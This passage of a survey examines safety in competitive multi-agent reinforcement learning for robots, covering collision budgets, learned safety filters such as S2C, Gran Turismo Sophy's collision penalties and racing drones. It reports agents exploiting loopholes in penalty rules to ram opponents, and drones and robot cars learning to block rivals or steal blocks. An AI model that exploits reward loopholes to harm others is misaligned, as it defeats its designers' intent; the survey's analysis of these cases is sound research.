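The policy has not changed, but it now collides at more than two and a half times the permitted rate. It exceeds the permitted rate whenever more than one in eleven opponents are non-yielding.

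The table compares the two policies. The last two rows score them with a fixed penalty, where a win adds 1 point and a collision subtracts 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, the scores are calculated with the same win rates even when the opponents change, although win rates are unlikely to stay the same in a real race.

| | Aggressive | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Races won | 70% | 50% |
| Collisions with yielding opponents | 1% | 0.5% |
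| Collisions with other opponents | 12% | 1% |
| Collisions in training | 1.55% | 0.525% |
| Collisions after deployment | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| Average score in training | 0.545 | 0.4475 |
| Average score after deployment | 0.16 | 0.43 |

In training, the aggressive policy scores 0.70 − 10 × 0.0155 = 0.545, which is higher than the patient policy's score. The same penalty strongly favours the patient policy when the opponents are those met in deployment. The designer chose a suitable weight for deployment but applied it in training against different opponents.

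The Lagrangian method does no better. The aggressive policy is within budget during training, so λ falls to zero and the agent only maximises its win rate. CPO would also allow the policy because it is within budget. Both methods work correctly here, since the aggressive policy is the better solution to the problem the designer set.

Retraining against the deployment opponents would help. The Lagrangian method would then push λ towards about 4.26, the weight at which the two policies score equally. At lower weights the aggressive policy scores higher but exceeds the budget, and at higher weights the patient policy scores higher but leaves most of the budget unused. The best solution is a mixture that races aggressively about 28% of the time and patiently otherwise, which meets the 2% budget exactly and wins about 55.5% of races. No fixed penalty makes this mixture the unique optimum, just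 as no fixed pair of bonuses worked for the agent that had to divide its time between two regions.

In self-play, the designer doesn't choose the 5%, because the opponents are copies of the learner. If the collision budget also counts their collisions, they may learn to give way whenever another car dives into a gap. Aggressive passes then cause fewer collisions in training, which makes them look safer and encourages more of them.

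Applying the 2% limit to each type of opponent separately would allow the patient policy and rule out the aggressive one, however rare non-yielding opponents are in training.

The result also depends on how well the designer has measured the collision rate. A policy with a true collision rate of 2.5% per race has almost a one in five chance of appearing to meet the budget by causing 20 or fewer collisions in 1,000 test races.

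If the measurement is accurate, a satisfied budget does guarantee something about new opponents. Suppose type i makes up a share p_i of opponents in training and p′_i after deployment, and the policy's collision rate against each type stays the same. Then the overall rates satisfy

$$V_{\text{deployment}}\le V_{\text{training}}\times\max_i\frac{p'_i}{p_i}$$

In the example, non-yielding opponents become eight times as common, so a policy that just meets the 2% budget in training could collide in up to 16% of races after deployment. If a type of opponent never appeared in training, its p_i is zero, and meeting the budget places no limit on how often the policy collides with it.

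## Can a safety layer be added after the skill has been learned?

A team that already has a strong racing or fighting policy may not want to retrain it under a limit on safety violations. Keeping the policy and adding a component that blocks its dangerous actions would take less work. It might also be safer, because the limit covers only the opponents met in training, whereas the component could account for anything an opponent might do. But the component has to detect danger early enough to avoid it, and the policy has to perform well even when the component blocks some of its actions.

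### Learning about danger on an easier task

A robot can learn what is dangerous on one task and use that knowledge on another. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, do this with a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a failure. The robot learns the critic on an easier task, where failures do little harm. If k is the number of steps until the robot fails and γ is a discount factor, the critic estimates

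$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{k}\big]$$

where γ^k counts as 0 if the robot never fails. On the harder task, the program samples several actions from the policy, discards any whose estimate is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If it discards them all, the robot takes the one with the lowest estimate. The policy keeps learning, but the critic no longer changes.

Early in training a robot moves almost at random, so even a careful step often comes just before a fall. A critic that learned from such runs would reject nearly every action. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already screens the robot's actions.

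The method was tested on three simulated tasks. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time while learning. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell into the lava in 1% of cases. Raising the threshold made this agent take more risk. At 0.05 it walked around the lava, and at 0.2 it took the bridge. A robot hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an unscreened policy turned the cube better.

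In theory, the robot stays within the threshold throughout its training on the new task if the critic is accurate, a safe action always exists, and practice covered every state and action that the new task involves. A new opponent can easily break the last condition. The discount factor can also let dangerous actions through. With γ = 0.9, an action that makes a fall certain 20 steps later scores only 0.12, which is below a threshold of 0.2.

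*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reuses several old policies at once. The method assumes all the tasks share one environment and differ only in which events earn rewards or costs. For each old policy, it stores successor features, the discounted totals of those events expected after taking an action and then following that policy. Suppose a delivery robot's old policy is expected to cover 40 metres and spend three steps on a wet floor. If a new task forbids wet floors, the robot can calculate that policy's cost without trying it.

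Let ψ_i(s,a) be the successor features of old policy i, and let w_r and w_c be the new task's weights for reward and cost. The robot then takes the action that achieves

$$\max_a\,\max_i\;\big[\psi_i(s,a)\cdot w_r-\lambda\,\psi_i(s,a)\cdot w_c\big]$$

The penalty weight λ has to suit the new task. To estimate it, the program repeatedly finds the old policy that scores best at the current λ, then uses that policy's predicted cost to adjust λ, as the Lagrangian method does. This requires no training on the new task. In a simulated building with four rooms, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Across three simulated settings, the method generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods tested, but it works only with a finite set of actions.

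Successor features, like a tuned penalty weight, depend on the other agents, so a new opponent makes the stored totals wrong even if the task is the same. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Srinivasan and colleagues included opponents in their tests.

An older method limits the damage instead of predicting the failure. Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, moved a policy for a robot arm from simulation to a real arm. They assumed that the worst damage is proportional to the torque T that the motors may apply. If p is the rate at which the arm breaks its safety rule, expected damage stays within a limit D as long as

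$$p\,T\le D$$

The arm starts with a low torque limit, and the program raises it as the measured rate p falls. With D = 1, a rate of 20% allows a torque of 5, and a rate of 5% allows 20. Before each change, the program adds a cautious allowance for the effects of the new limit and the updated policy. While the limit is low, the robot is too weak to win a contest. The limit applies whatever other people do, but p depends on who was there when the team measured it.

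### How a filter looks ahead

A safety filter is more ambitious because it is meant to prevent every failure. Some filters are derived from equations of motion, and a rule-based planner can serve a similar purpose in a car. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal version. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever. A perfect filter replaces any action that could take the agent out of Ω and leaves every other action unchanged.

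Many states outside Ω look safe. A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs half a metre to stop. If it is heading straight for the edge of the field from 40 centimetres away, it is still inside, but it will end up 10 centimetres over the line whatever it does. A filter that measured only the current distance to the edge would act too late.

For a single agent, Oh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal with a perfect filter, and is deployed with that filter, achieves as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. The filter blocks only actions that a safe policy could not have used.

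An opponent complicates this, because Ω must now contain only states from which the robot can stay safe whatever the opponent does. One way to find them is to train two policies against each other. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. A defending policy π tries to keep the margin up, and an adversary σ tries to bring it down:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\sigma}\,\min_{t\ge 0}\,g(s_t)$$

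The value V(s) is the smallest margin that the robot will ever have if both sides play as well as they can. If V(s) is negative, the adversary can force a failure. Unlike a cost budget, V depends only on the worst moment.

Training produces three networks. The defending policy becomes the filter's fallback and takes over in an emergency. A safety critic estimates the value of the game after each action, so the filter can compare actions. The adversary supplies the attacks that the other two learn from.

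Here, competition trains the safeguard instead of the skill. *MAGICS* (2024) presents an algorithm for the game between safeguard and attacker, proves that it converges to a local equilibrium, and reports that it beat earlier methods in tests that included a real four-legged robot. Because the equilibrium is only local, a very different attacker could still defeat the safeguard, as attackers did with KataGo. The algorithm also needs second derivatives of the networks, which take a lot of computation.

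### A theorem for two careful players

Wu and colleagues, who designed the touchdown game for four-legged robots, combined such a filter with self-play in September 2026 in a method called Safety to Competence (S2C). Its theory starts from a safety-critical Markov game, in which each player has two safety margins. One depends only on the player's own state, such as its distance from the ground and from the edge of the field, and the other depends on both players, such as the distance between them. A player's total margin is the smaller of the two, and the game ends as soon as either player's total margin turns negative.

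If only one player's margin is negative, that player loses. If both are negative, as in a collision, a fault rule like the one in the touchdown game assigns fault to exactly one of them, which keeps the game zero-sum.

The filtered game is the original game with a perfect filter added to each player. By the theorem, if two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game, then the same policies with the same filters form an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. Each policy, with its filter, then has zero exploitability against safe opponents.

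To prove this, suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. A perfect filter does not alter safe actions, so the player could have made the same switch in the filtered game and gained just as much. This contradicts the assumption that the first pair of policies was an equilibrium of the filtered game.

The theorem assumes that both players stay safe, so it does not rule out a reckless player beating a careful one more often than not. Suppose two careful robots would each win half their games against each other. A reckless opponent sprints for the line and falls over in 10% of games, all of which it loses. If it wins 70% of the others, it wins 63% of games overall. A perfect filter would still keep the careful robot safe, but the robot would lose more often.

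The theorem also assumes that perfect filters exist and that the game starts in a state where both can work. Fault decides which robot loses, but a collision makes both robots' margins negative, so a perfect filter would have to avoid contact even with an opponent that is trying to ram the robot. On a 5.2 by 3 metre field, there may be many positions from which no robot could avoid contact.

### Filter first, tactics second

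S2C trains the filter before the robots learn to play:

1. For each player, *MAGICS* trains a fallback policy, an adversary and a safety critic. The reward concerns only safety, so these networks learn nothing about touchdowns.
2. The designers build the finished filter into the simulator. From then on, every action passes through it.
3. Each robot learns its tactics by PPO. It plays the other robot's latest policy or, with a probability of 35%, an earlier policy from a pool, with a preference for opponents that it beats about half the time.
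4. The robot keeps the same filter when it leaves the simulator.

The policy earns 1 point for reaching the opponent's line first and loses 1 point if the opponent reaches its line first. An additional reward for moving well helps early in training and then fades out. The policy receives no penalty when the filter corrects it and no information about how the filter works. Because the filter is active during training, the policy learns from the effects of the corrected actions.

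At every step, the policy proposes movements for the robot's 12 leg joints, and the filter checks them against the worst reply the opponent could make. If the critic rates the action as safe, the robot carries it out. If not, the filter searches for the closest action that the critic rates as safe, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none.

Feints and sudden stops appeared earlier in training with S2C than with the other methods. Wu and colleagues believe this is because the filter brakes or steadies the robot near danger, so the policy doesn't have to learn where the limits are by falling over.

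### Adding the filter at the end

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four methods that build safety into the policy's training: early termination, a fixed penalty, constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method. They trained each with five random seeds and the same network design and schedule. They then attached S2C's filter to the finished policies without further training, which gave four more methods to compare.

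All nine played one another in two simulated games. In the symmetric game, each robot tries to reach the other's line. In the asymmetric game, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out, which leads to more close contact. The safe rate is the share of games in which the robot's margin never turns negative. The arrows show the change when the filter was added.

| Method | Symmetric: games won | Symmetric: safe rate | Asymmetric: games won | Asymmetric: safe rate |
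|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0% → 51.3% | 84.2% → 87.6% | 68.1% → 46.0% | 69.7% → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% → 53.5% | 75.9% → 89.2% | 51.4% → 41.6% | 68.9% → 76.6% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 37.6% → 40.5% | 65.3% → 84.3% | 22.3% → 30.6% | 46.9% → 71.4% |
| Lagrangian method | 37.2% → 44.6% | 69.1% → 91.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% | 67.6% → 75.7% |

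In the symmetric game, the late filter made all four baselines safer. The Lagrangian policy's safe rate rose by 22.4 points and ended slightly above S2C's. But no baseline's share of wins changed by more than 7.4 points, and the best filtered baseline still won 23 points fewer than S2C. Because their safe rates were nearly equal, S2C and the filtered Lagrangian policy differed almost entirely in skill.

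Adding the filter after training worked less well in the asymmetric game. The early termination policy, the strongest baseline there, won about a third fewer games with the filter and was no safer. The penalty and Lagrangian policies became about eight points safer, but their win rates fell by 10 and 13.5 points. Only constrained policy optimisation, the weakest of the four, improved on both measures. The filter made every policy safer only in the symmetric game, although Wu and colleagues write that it improved safety in every case.

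An average can also hide differences between training runs. The filter reduced the standard deviation of the five early-termination policies' safe rates from 18.5 points to 7.6, probably by making the most dangerous policy safer and the safest ones less safe. The same policies' win rates had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so S2C's lead of about nine points over unfiltered early termination is less certain than its lead over the filtered version.

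Wu and colleagues attribute the baselines' loss of skill to training without a filter. A policy trained this way never learns which of its actions the filter will change, so it may keep proposing the same unsafe move, which the filter stops each time. Control engineers call this back-and-forth chattering.

Tests without opponents support this explanation. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a PPO policy to fly a small drone along a set path. When the filter was added only after training, it and the policy interfered with each other, and the drone followed the path badly. The drone flew more smoothly and accurately when the policy had trained with the filter.

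*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for a simulated car that earns points for circling quickly inside a walled area. A policy trained with the filter in place scored 19.2 on average, with no violations. A policy trained without the filter, which was added only afterwards, scored 9.0, and its safe rate was 98.4%. A new policy trained behind an already finished filter scored 18.5, again with no violations. Learning a new skill behind an existing filter therefore works much better than adding a filter to an existing skill.

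Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy trained with a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it, much as agents in SMACv2 seemed to rely on the game to block impossible attacks. The researchers suggest reducing the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter makes, so that the policy learns to propose safe actions itself. S2C does not do this, so its policies may be unsafe if the filter fails.

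None of these studies took a finished competitive policy and trained it further with the filter on. This compromise would keep much of the earlier training and let the policy adapt to the filter. It would also be a fairer test of whether competitive skill persists under a new constraint, since all four of Wu and colleagues' baselines had already trained with some incentive to be safe.

### Twenty rounds against a human

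Wu and colleagues then ran the asymmetric game on a real field, with a Unitree Go2 robot playing against a human. They ran ten trials in each role for S2C and the four original baselines, but did not test the baselines with the added filter. The table gives the number of trials out of ten.

| Method | Attacking: touchdowns | Attacking: no violation | Defending: human held off | Defending: no violation |
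|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Early termination | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lagrangian method | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

S2C did best at the task in both roles, although no policy had met a human in training. But the samples are tiny. Eight safe trials out of ten are compatible with a true safe rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and a lead of seven touchdowns to five could easily be luck. S2C's lead over the other three baselines is more convincing. A safe rate also means little by itself. As a defender, the robot in the last row never broke a rule, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the human.

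The human ran fastest against S2C, with an average peak speed of 2.14 metres per second when the robot attacked and 2.40 when it defended. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that S2C faced the hardest opposition. The difference may be partly a side effect of falls, because a trial that ends early with a fall gives the human less time to speed up.

The setting also made filtering easier. Two base stations tracked devices worn by the robot and the human, which gave the filter their positions and movements. A delivery robot would have to estimate these from its own sensors, with people and obstacles blocking its view.

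### When the filter fails

Even with its safety filter, S2C broke a safety limit in one simulated game in ten in the symmetric version and about one in eight in the asymmetric one. These rates are acceptable for robots on a padded field but far too high for machines operating among the public. The published rates don't separate falls from collisions, and Wu and colleagues count a collision against both robots, so the opponent may have caused some of these violations.

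Part of the problem is that S2C's filter relies on a learned critic. Oh and colleagues compared two filters on a simulated car with no opponent. The first relied on a learned critic and let some violations through. The second simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car could still come safely to rest. It had no violations in training on two tasks with five random seeds each. This check works because a stopped car is safe. A running robot can fall while trying to stop, and an opponent can run into it once it has stopped. The simulation would also have to predict the opponent's actions.

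Learned filters can do much better when no adversary is trying to defeat them. Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk near areas that represented people, and it stayed out of them in 99.95% of runs. When they pushed the robot at the start, it stayed out in 85.5% of runs, compared with 21.5% for a robot without a filter. Some pushes left no safe action, so a filter that only searches for safe actions would find none. Their filter instead moves towards the action with the least predicted harm, so the robot lets itself fall away from the protected area. They state that the learned controller has no formal guarantee, and they report no safety statistics from their demonstrations on a real robot.

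S2C's resistance to exploitation is also only partly tested. In the symmetric game, the win rate of its strongest tournament opponent against it was 11 percentage points higher than that opponent's loss rate. For each of the eight other competitors, the strongest opponent's margin was between 54 and 75 points. The tournament included unfiltered policies, so S2C coped with some reckless opponents that the theorem doesn't cover. But none of them had trained specifically to beat S2C. An attacker that had could look for ways to make the robot fall as well as to win.

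All of S2C's results come from one kind of game on one small field. Oh and colleagues point out that a team can reuse a filter for any number of policies, as long as the machine's physics and the definition of failure stay the same. A robot that moves from the touchdown field to a warehouse has the same legs and motors, but it must now avoid shelves, ramps and several people at once. Its filter was trained on a flat field with one opponent, so it would need retraining before the robot could safely use any of its tactics.

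## Does racing against others make real robots safer or more reckless?

S2C's robots competed with a filter that blocked dangerous moves. Most racing agents have no such filter, so their behaviour depends on how the reward treats contact and which opponents they trained against. Racing creates conflicting incentives, because a driver usually loses by crashing or by always giving way.

### Setting the price of contact

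Sony AI built an agent called Gran Turismo Sophy to race in the video game Gran Turismo Sport. The cars are simulated, but the designers had to work with vague rules of conduct, a problem that also arises with real robots. Racing allows a little accidental contact, and human stewards decide which collisions deserve a penalty. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agent received information from the game about whether contact had occurred, but not about who was to blame.

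The agent earned its main reward for progress along the track. With only this reward, it tended to follow a fast opponent instead of risking a pass, so the designers added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. They then had to decide how heavily to penalize collisions.

Sony AI first penalised its racing agent for every collision, whoever caused it. According to the company's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the agent sometimes became too cautious, braking near opponents or letting them through. When the team made the penalty very large, the agent pulled over, waited for everyone to pass and then drove round alone.

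The team next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand. Every version left loopholes that let the agent hit an opponent without a penalty. A week before the first public event, in July 2021, the agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked aggressively in a test against expert drivers. The feedback was that stewards would disqualify them from a real race.

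The final reward combined three penalties:

| Penalty | When it applies | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Any collision | Every contact with another car, regardless of fault | Fixed |
| Rear-end | The agent hits a car in front | Grows with the square of the difference in speed |
| Unsporting collision | The agent rear-ends or sideswipes a car on a straight, or collides in a bend without having been hit from behind | Fixed |

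The last penalty applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks. The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, and the other two punished clearly bad driving more heavily. For example, hitting the car in front at a speed difference of 20 km/h brings four times the penalty of hitting it at a difference of 10 km/h.

Four Sophy cars lost the July event to four of the world's best players, 86 points to 70. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the agent had been too aggressive at first, and lost because it had become too timid. After further changes, Sophy won the October rematch 104–52.

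Sophy's conduct was acceptable but no better than the humans'. In July, the Sophy cars received two penalties for collisions and a warning, while the humans received one penalty. In the October race at Sarthe, Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans received one penalty and two warnings. There were too few incidents to rank the two teams on conduct, but they show that an agent can win comfortably and still break the rules occasionally.

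Competition alone did not teach Sophy to race sportingly. Wurman and colleagues also trained versions without some or all of the collision penalties. These were noticeably more aggressive, and the test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

### Rough company and timid drivers

The penalty for any collision made the early agent timid, yet the winning agent had it too. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving near other cars and to better training opponents. To test the effect of opponents, the team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups and raced them against the October version:

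| Training opponents | Result |
|---|---|
| The game's built-in drivers | Middling scores and many collisions |
| Earlier agents that tended to cause accidents | Uncompetitive, because they avoided other cars |
| Built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents | Best scores and fewest unsporting collisions |

The agents in the second row had learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. This supports the earlier argument that a penalty weight is tuned to particular opponents. A designer who found the agent too timid might lower the penalty when the real problem was the opponents it had trained against.

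Wurman and colleagues found plain self-play inadequate for a similar reason. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself doesn't expect this, so it hits the human's car and is penalized. This differs from Go, where a player is never penalized for an opponent's mistake.

Self-play also left gaps in what the agent practised. If an opponent always drives on the right of a long straight, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human who keeps left can easily block it. With advice from a retired competitive player, the team set up many variations of important situations and made some opponents follow chosen racing lines.

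The start at Sarthe remained difficult. Eight copies of Sophy could get through the first bends fairly smoothly, but some cars always bumped when humans were in the field. The team therefore used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterwards. In the October race, the leading Sophy car still collided with a human in those first bends. It slid off the track and fell to last place, but went on to win.

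People also chose which versions of Sophy raced. Training produced many saved policies that differed slightly in skill and conduct. A committee compared their lap times, collisions and results, and test drivers raced against the shortlisted policies. Sophy's sportsmanship therefore came partly from this selection, which a team would have to repeat for a new task.

Later racing agents have kept explicit collision penalties. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for touching another car and another that grows with the square of the difference in speed. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) reports that automatically generated rewards generally included collision penalties. *Autonomous overtaking trajectory optimization using reinforcement learning and opponent pose estimation* (2026) also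 includes one in its reward for small-scale racing cars, which learn from races between two copies of one policy.

### Drones rewarded for getting there first

Sophy trained and raced in the same game, so it never had to cross a sim-to-real gap. Pasumarti and colleagues, in their project at the University of Pennsylvania, trained racing drones in simulation and flew them on real hardware without further training. Each drone weighed 32 grams. Two networks learned together by racing each other, and the researchers kept whichever earned more. A drone scored as follows:

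| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while ahead | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while ahead | 50 |
| A crash that ends its race | −2 |
| A time step in contact, without such a crash | −0.1 |

Rapid turning also incurs a small deduction. A lap takes six gate passes, so a drone that leads throughout earns 110 points per lap and one that trails throughout earns 30. The crash penalty is tiny by comparison, but a crash also ends the drone's race, and losing all further points is a stronger reason to avoid crashing.

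For comparison, the researchers trained three other policies:

| Policy | Trained with a rival? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Solo progress | No | Every bit of progress towards the next gate |
| Solo gates | No | Gates and laps |
| Duel progress | Yes | Progress towards the gate, and ground gained on the rival |
| Duel gates (the new method) | Yes | Gates and laps, with more for being ahead |

In simulation, the duel gates policy won 91% of its races on average. Its advantage was clearest on tracks with obstacles, where the progress policies failed because going around an obstacle can require briefly moving away from the next gate.

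On the real drones, the duel gates policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the solo progress policy. The duel gates policy also crashed less often per lap. Neither policy had crashed in the corresponding simulations, so simulated crash rates did not predict which policy would be safer on hardware.

The rival may not be the cause of this, since the two policies also had different rewards. The duel progress policy also trained against a rival, and it transferred badly. Comparing the real-world speed gaps of the duel gates and solo gates policies would have isolated the effect of competition. Pasumarti and colleagues suspect that a rival acts as a form of domain randomisation, since it keeps putting the learner in new situations, but they leave this for later work.

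Each pair of policies also ran only three real races on each track tested. A policy no better than its opponent would win all three about one time in eight if no race ended in a draw.

### Three draws with a weak opponent

The duel progress policy flew so badly on the real drones that it consistently lost to the two solo policies. It drew all three races against the duel gates policy, with both drones crashing each time. The duel gates drone crashed twice while clearly ahead and once at the start, when both drones rushed for the central gate.

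This resembles the case of the simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay on the ground, except that nobody had trained the duel progress policy to cause crashes. It flew poorly, in a way the duel gates policy had never encountered.

Pasumarti and colleagues point out that the sim-to-real gap is harder to predict when another agent is involved. The opponent also behaves differently on real hardware, so the learner has to respond to behaviour that neither agent produced in simulation.

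*Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different cause of the gap. Researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent built small robot cars that drive under hollow blocks, lift them and carry them away. In the competitive game, two teams each try to build a two-storey structure, but the arena has one block too few for both to finish.

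The training simulator moves every robot one step at a time, all together. Real robots take longer to turn than to keep going straight, so one may finish its move while another is still halfway through. A plan that relies on two robots arriving together can then fail, even if each robot moves exactly as intended. The researchers' remedy, out-of-distribution state initialisation (OODSI), works like this:

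1. Train the policy in the simple simulator.
2. Run it in a more realistic simulator, or on the real robots, and record the situations that arise.
3. Use some of these situations as starting points for new games in the simple simulator.
4. Train the policy again, so that it learns to continue from them.

The table shows the share of competitive games that either team managed to win. In the remaining games, neither team finished its building.

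| Training method | Simple simulator | More realistic simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PPO with randomly skipped actions | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| PPO with OODSI | 75.7% | 53.3% |
| PPO with both | 72.1% | 66.7% |

The two additions together recovered most of the lost performance. But each figure in the last column comes from only 30 games, and the "sim-to-real" comparison is between two simulators. The team also ran the robots in the real arena but published no success rates for those runs. OODSI is also limited in competitive tasks because its recorded situations come from games against a familiar opponent, and a new opponent could create different ones.

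### Learned blocking

The Pennsylvania drones learned to block rivals without being rewarded for it. In one real race, the drone that was slightly ahead flew wide as it entered a gate, pushing its rival outwards into the gate's frame.

Such a move can increase a drone's reward. A drone that trails throughout earns 30 points per lap, but it can earn 110 if its rival crashes. The crash penalty applies only to the drone that crashes, not to the one blocking it. This does not prove that the policy learned to cause crashes on purpose, since flying wide also defends a lead when the rival stays in the air.

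Competition also made the drones fly faster and less cautiously. On the more complex track, the duel gates policy averaged 5.9 metres per second against an active rival and 5.3 once the rival had crashed. It went through the final gate at 8.3 metres per second with the rival still racing and at 5.4 after the crash. Pasumarti and colleagues describe the slower flight as risk-averse, because the drone no longer needed to hurry to collect the points for being first.

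The craft robots went further. One drove into the other team's area and raised a block to stop them finishing, a tactic that Zhao and colleagues also saw on the real robots. Another took a block from the opponents' structure to complete its own team's building. Both tactics make sense in a zero-sum game.

At each step, a rule-based mask strictly limited the craft robots' movements by replacing impossible or dangerous actions with a stop, for instance when a robot tried to leave a block sideways instead of driving out forwards. The mask also ruled out actions the designers considered unhelpful, which sped up learning. But none of its rules protected the other team's work, so a robot could steal a block using only permitted movements.

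Blocking is an accepted part of motor racing, and Sophy also learned it. In a warehouse, it would usually be a nuisance or a hazard. Penalties for contact don't prevent it, as the drone that forced its rival into the gate shows. A designer can remove much of the incentive by rewarding each robot for its own deliveries rather than for being ahead of the others, but this also removes much of the competition.

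### A league of drones

The strongest claim that racing makes robots safe comes from *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from a joint project between the University of Zurich and Google DeepMind. Its 220-gram drones fly at up to 22 metres per second on a 75-metre track with seven gates. Up to four drones race at once, which makes collisions harder to avoid than in a duel, where the leader can fly away from its opponent.

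The drones learned by a simpler form of league training than AlphaStar's. One policy learned at a time, by PPO, and met two groups of opponents:

- In 75% of cases, the training program drew an opponent from the learner's own earlier copies and favoured recent ones.
- Otherwise, it drew one from 20 frozen policies. Four of these had trained alone for speed and could not see other drones. The other sixteen were copies, saved at various stages of training, of four policies that had learned together, each with its own network.

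At first the opponents were invisible and the learner could fly through them. Once it could handle the track, the program made them visible and solid.

At each step the learner received

$$r = r_{\text{progress}} - r_{\text{turning}} - r_{\text{proximity}} + r_{\text{rank}}$$

It earned 1 point for each metre of progress towards the next gate. The rank term paid 0.01 points per step for first place and 0.0025 for last place in a race of four. The proximity penalty applied when the nearest opponent was less than 20 centimetres away:

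$$r_{\text{proximity}}=(\lambda v+1)\,e^{-7(x-0.1)/0.1}$$

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second, x is the distance to the opponent in metres, and the weight λ is 0.01. A drone flying straight for the gate at 20 metres per second gains 0.4 points in a step of a fiftieth of a second. At 15 centimetres from an opponent, the penalty takes away less than 0.04 of this. At 12 centimetres it takes about 0.3, and at 10 centimetres, the distance that counts as a collision, it takes 1.2.

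A collision with another drone carried a further fixed penalty of one point, plus an amount that grew with speed. In nine cases out of ten it also ended the learner's race, and the lost future progress was worth much more than the direct penalties. With the study's discount factor of 0.985, that progress is worth about 27 points for a drone gaining 0.4 points per step.

Winning, by contrast, added very little to the reward. A three-lap race lasts about 16 seconds, or 800 steps, so leading from start to finish earns about 6 points more than staying last, while about 225 points are available for progress. A Pennsylvania drone can more than triple its points by leading, so it has far more to gain from a risky attempt to get ahead.

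To compare training methods, the Zurich team ran 64,000 simulated races, with 1,000 combinations of opponents and 64 starting arrangements. League-trained drones completed more of the course on average than those trained by any other method. Their laps averaged 4.96 seconds, only 0.03 seconds longer than those of drones trained alone, which crashed in most of their races.

The drones trained alone also took first place more often than any others. They flew as fast as possible and won when they didn't crash. Reckless flying may therefore be the better strategy when only the winner is rewarded. In these races, safer flying was an advantage only when the scoring also rewarded finishing.

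### Did safety arise without constraints?

The paper says the drones learned safe behaviour "without explicit safety constraints". The project page of Zurich's Robotics & Perception Group goes further, saying the path to robots that coexist safely lies "not in isolated safety constraints, but in the rigorous demands of multi-agent interaction".

The first claim is right in the narrow sense that the drones had no cost budget or safety filter, and nothing in their training guaranteed a maximum crash rate. But the designers did train the drones to avoid collisions, by penalising close approaches, adding a further penalty for collisions and ending most races in which the learner hit another drone.

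In another experiment, the team varied λ, which sets how strongly speed increases the penalties for proximity and for hitting another drone. As λ rose, the drones flew more slowly, took fewer risks and completed more of the course. With the chosen value, four league-trained drones completed over 89% of the course on average. Varying λ could not show what drones learn from competition alone, because both penalties have fixed parts that would remain even with λ at zero.

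What the varied opponents add is easier to see in comparisons that leave the penalties alone:

| Comparison | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained alone or in the league | Sight of opponents, practice with them, and penalties for approaching or hitting them | Average crash rate of 77.99% or 23.30% |
| Groups that trained together, or copies of one member | Familiarity with the other drones | Almost no collisions, or about 60% of the course completed |
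| Earlier copies only, or the league | The 20 frozen opponents | Both about 90% of the course with four drones, but the league did better with more |
| Lower or higher λ | Penalty weight | Faster and riskier, or slower and safer |

The first comparison has the study's most striking numbers, averaged over simulated races with one to eight copies of the same policy. But it is the least informative about competition, because the drones trained alone couldn't see one another. When four copies raced, they flew the same line towards the first gate, and the chance of a collision there was 85%. Almost any policy that could see its opponents and had a reason to avoid them should do better.

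In the second comparison, drones that had trained together settled on racing lines that kept them apart, but when four copies of one drone raced, they all tried to fly the same line. Each drone had learned from the collision penalty to avoid its training partners, but not drones in general.

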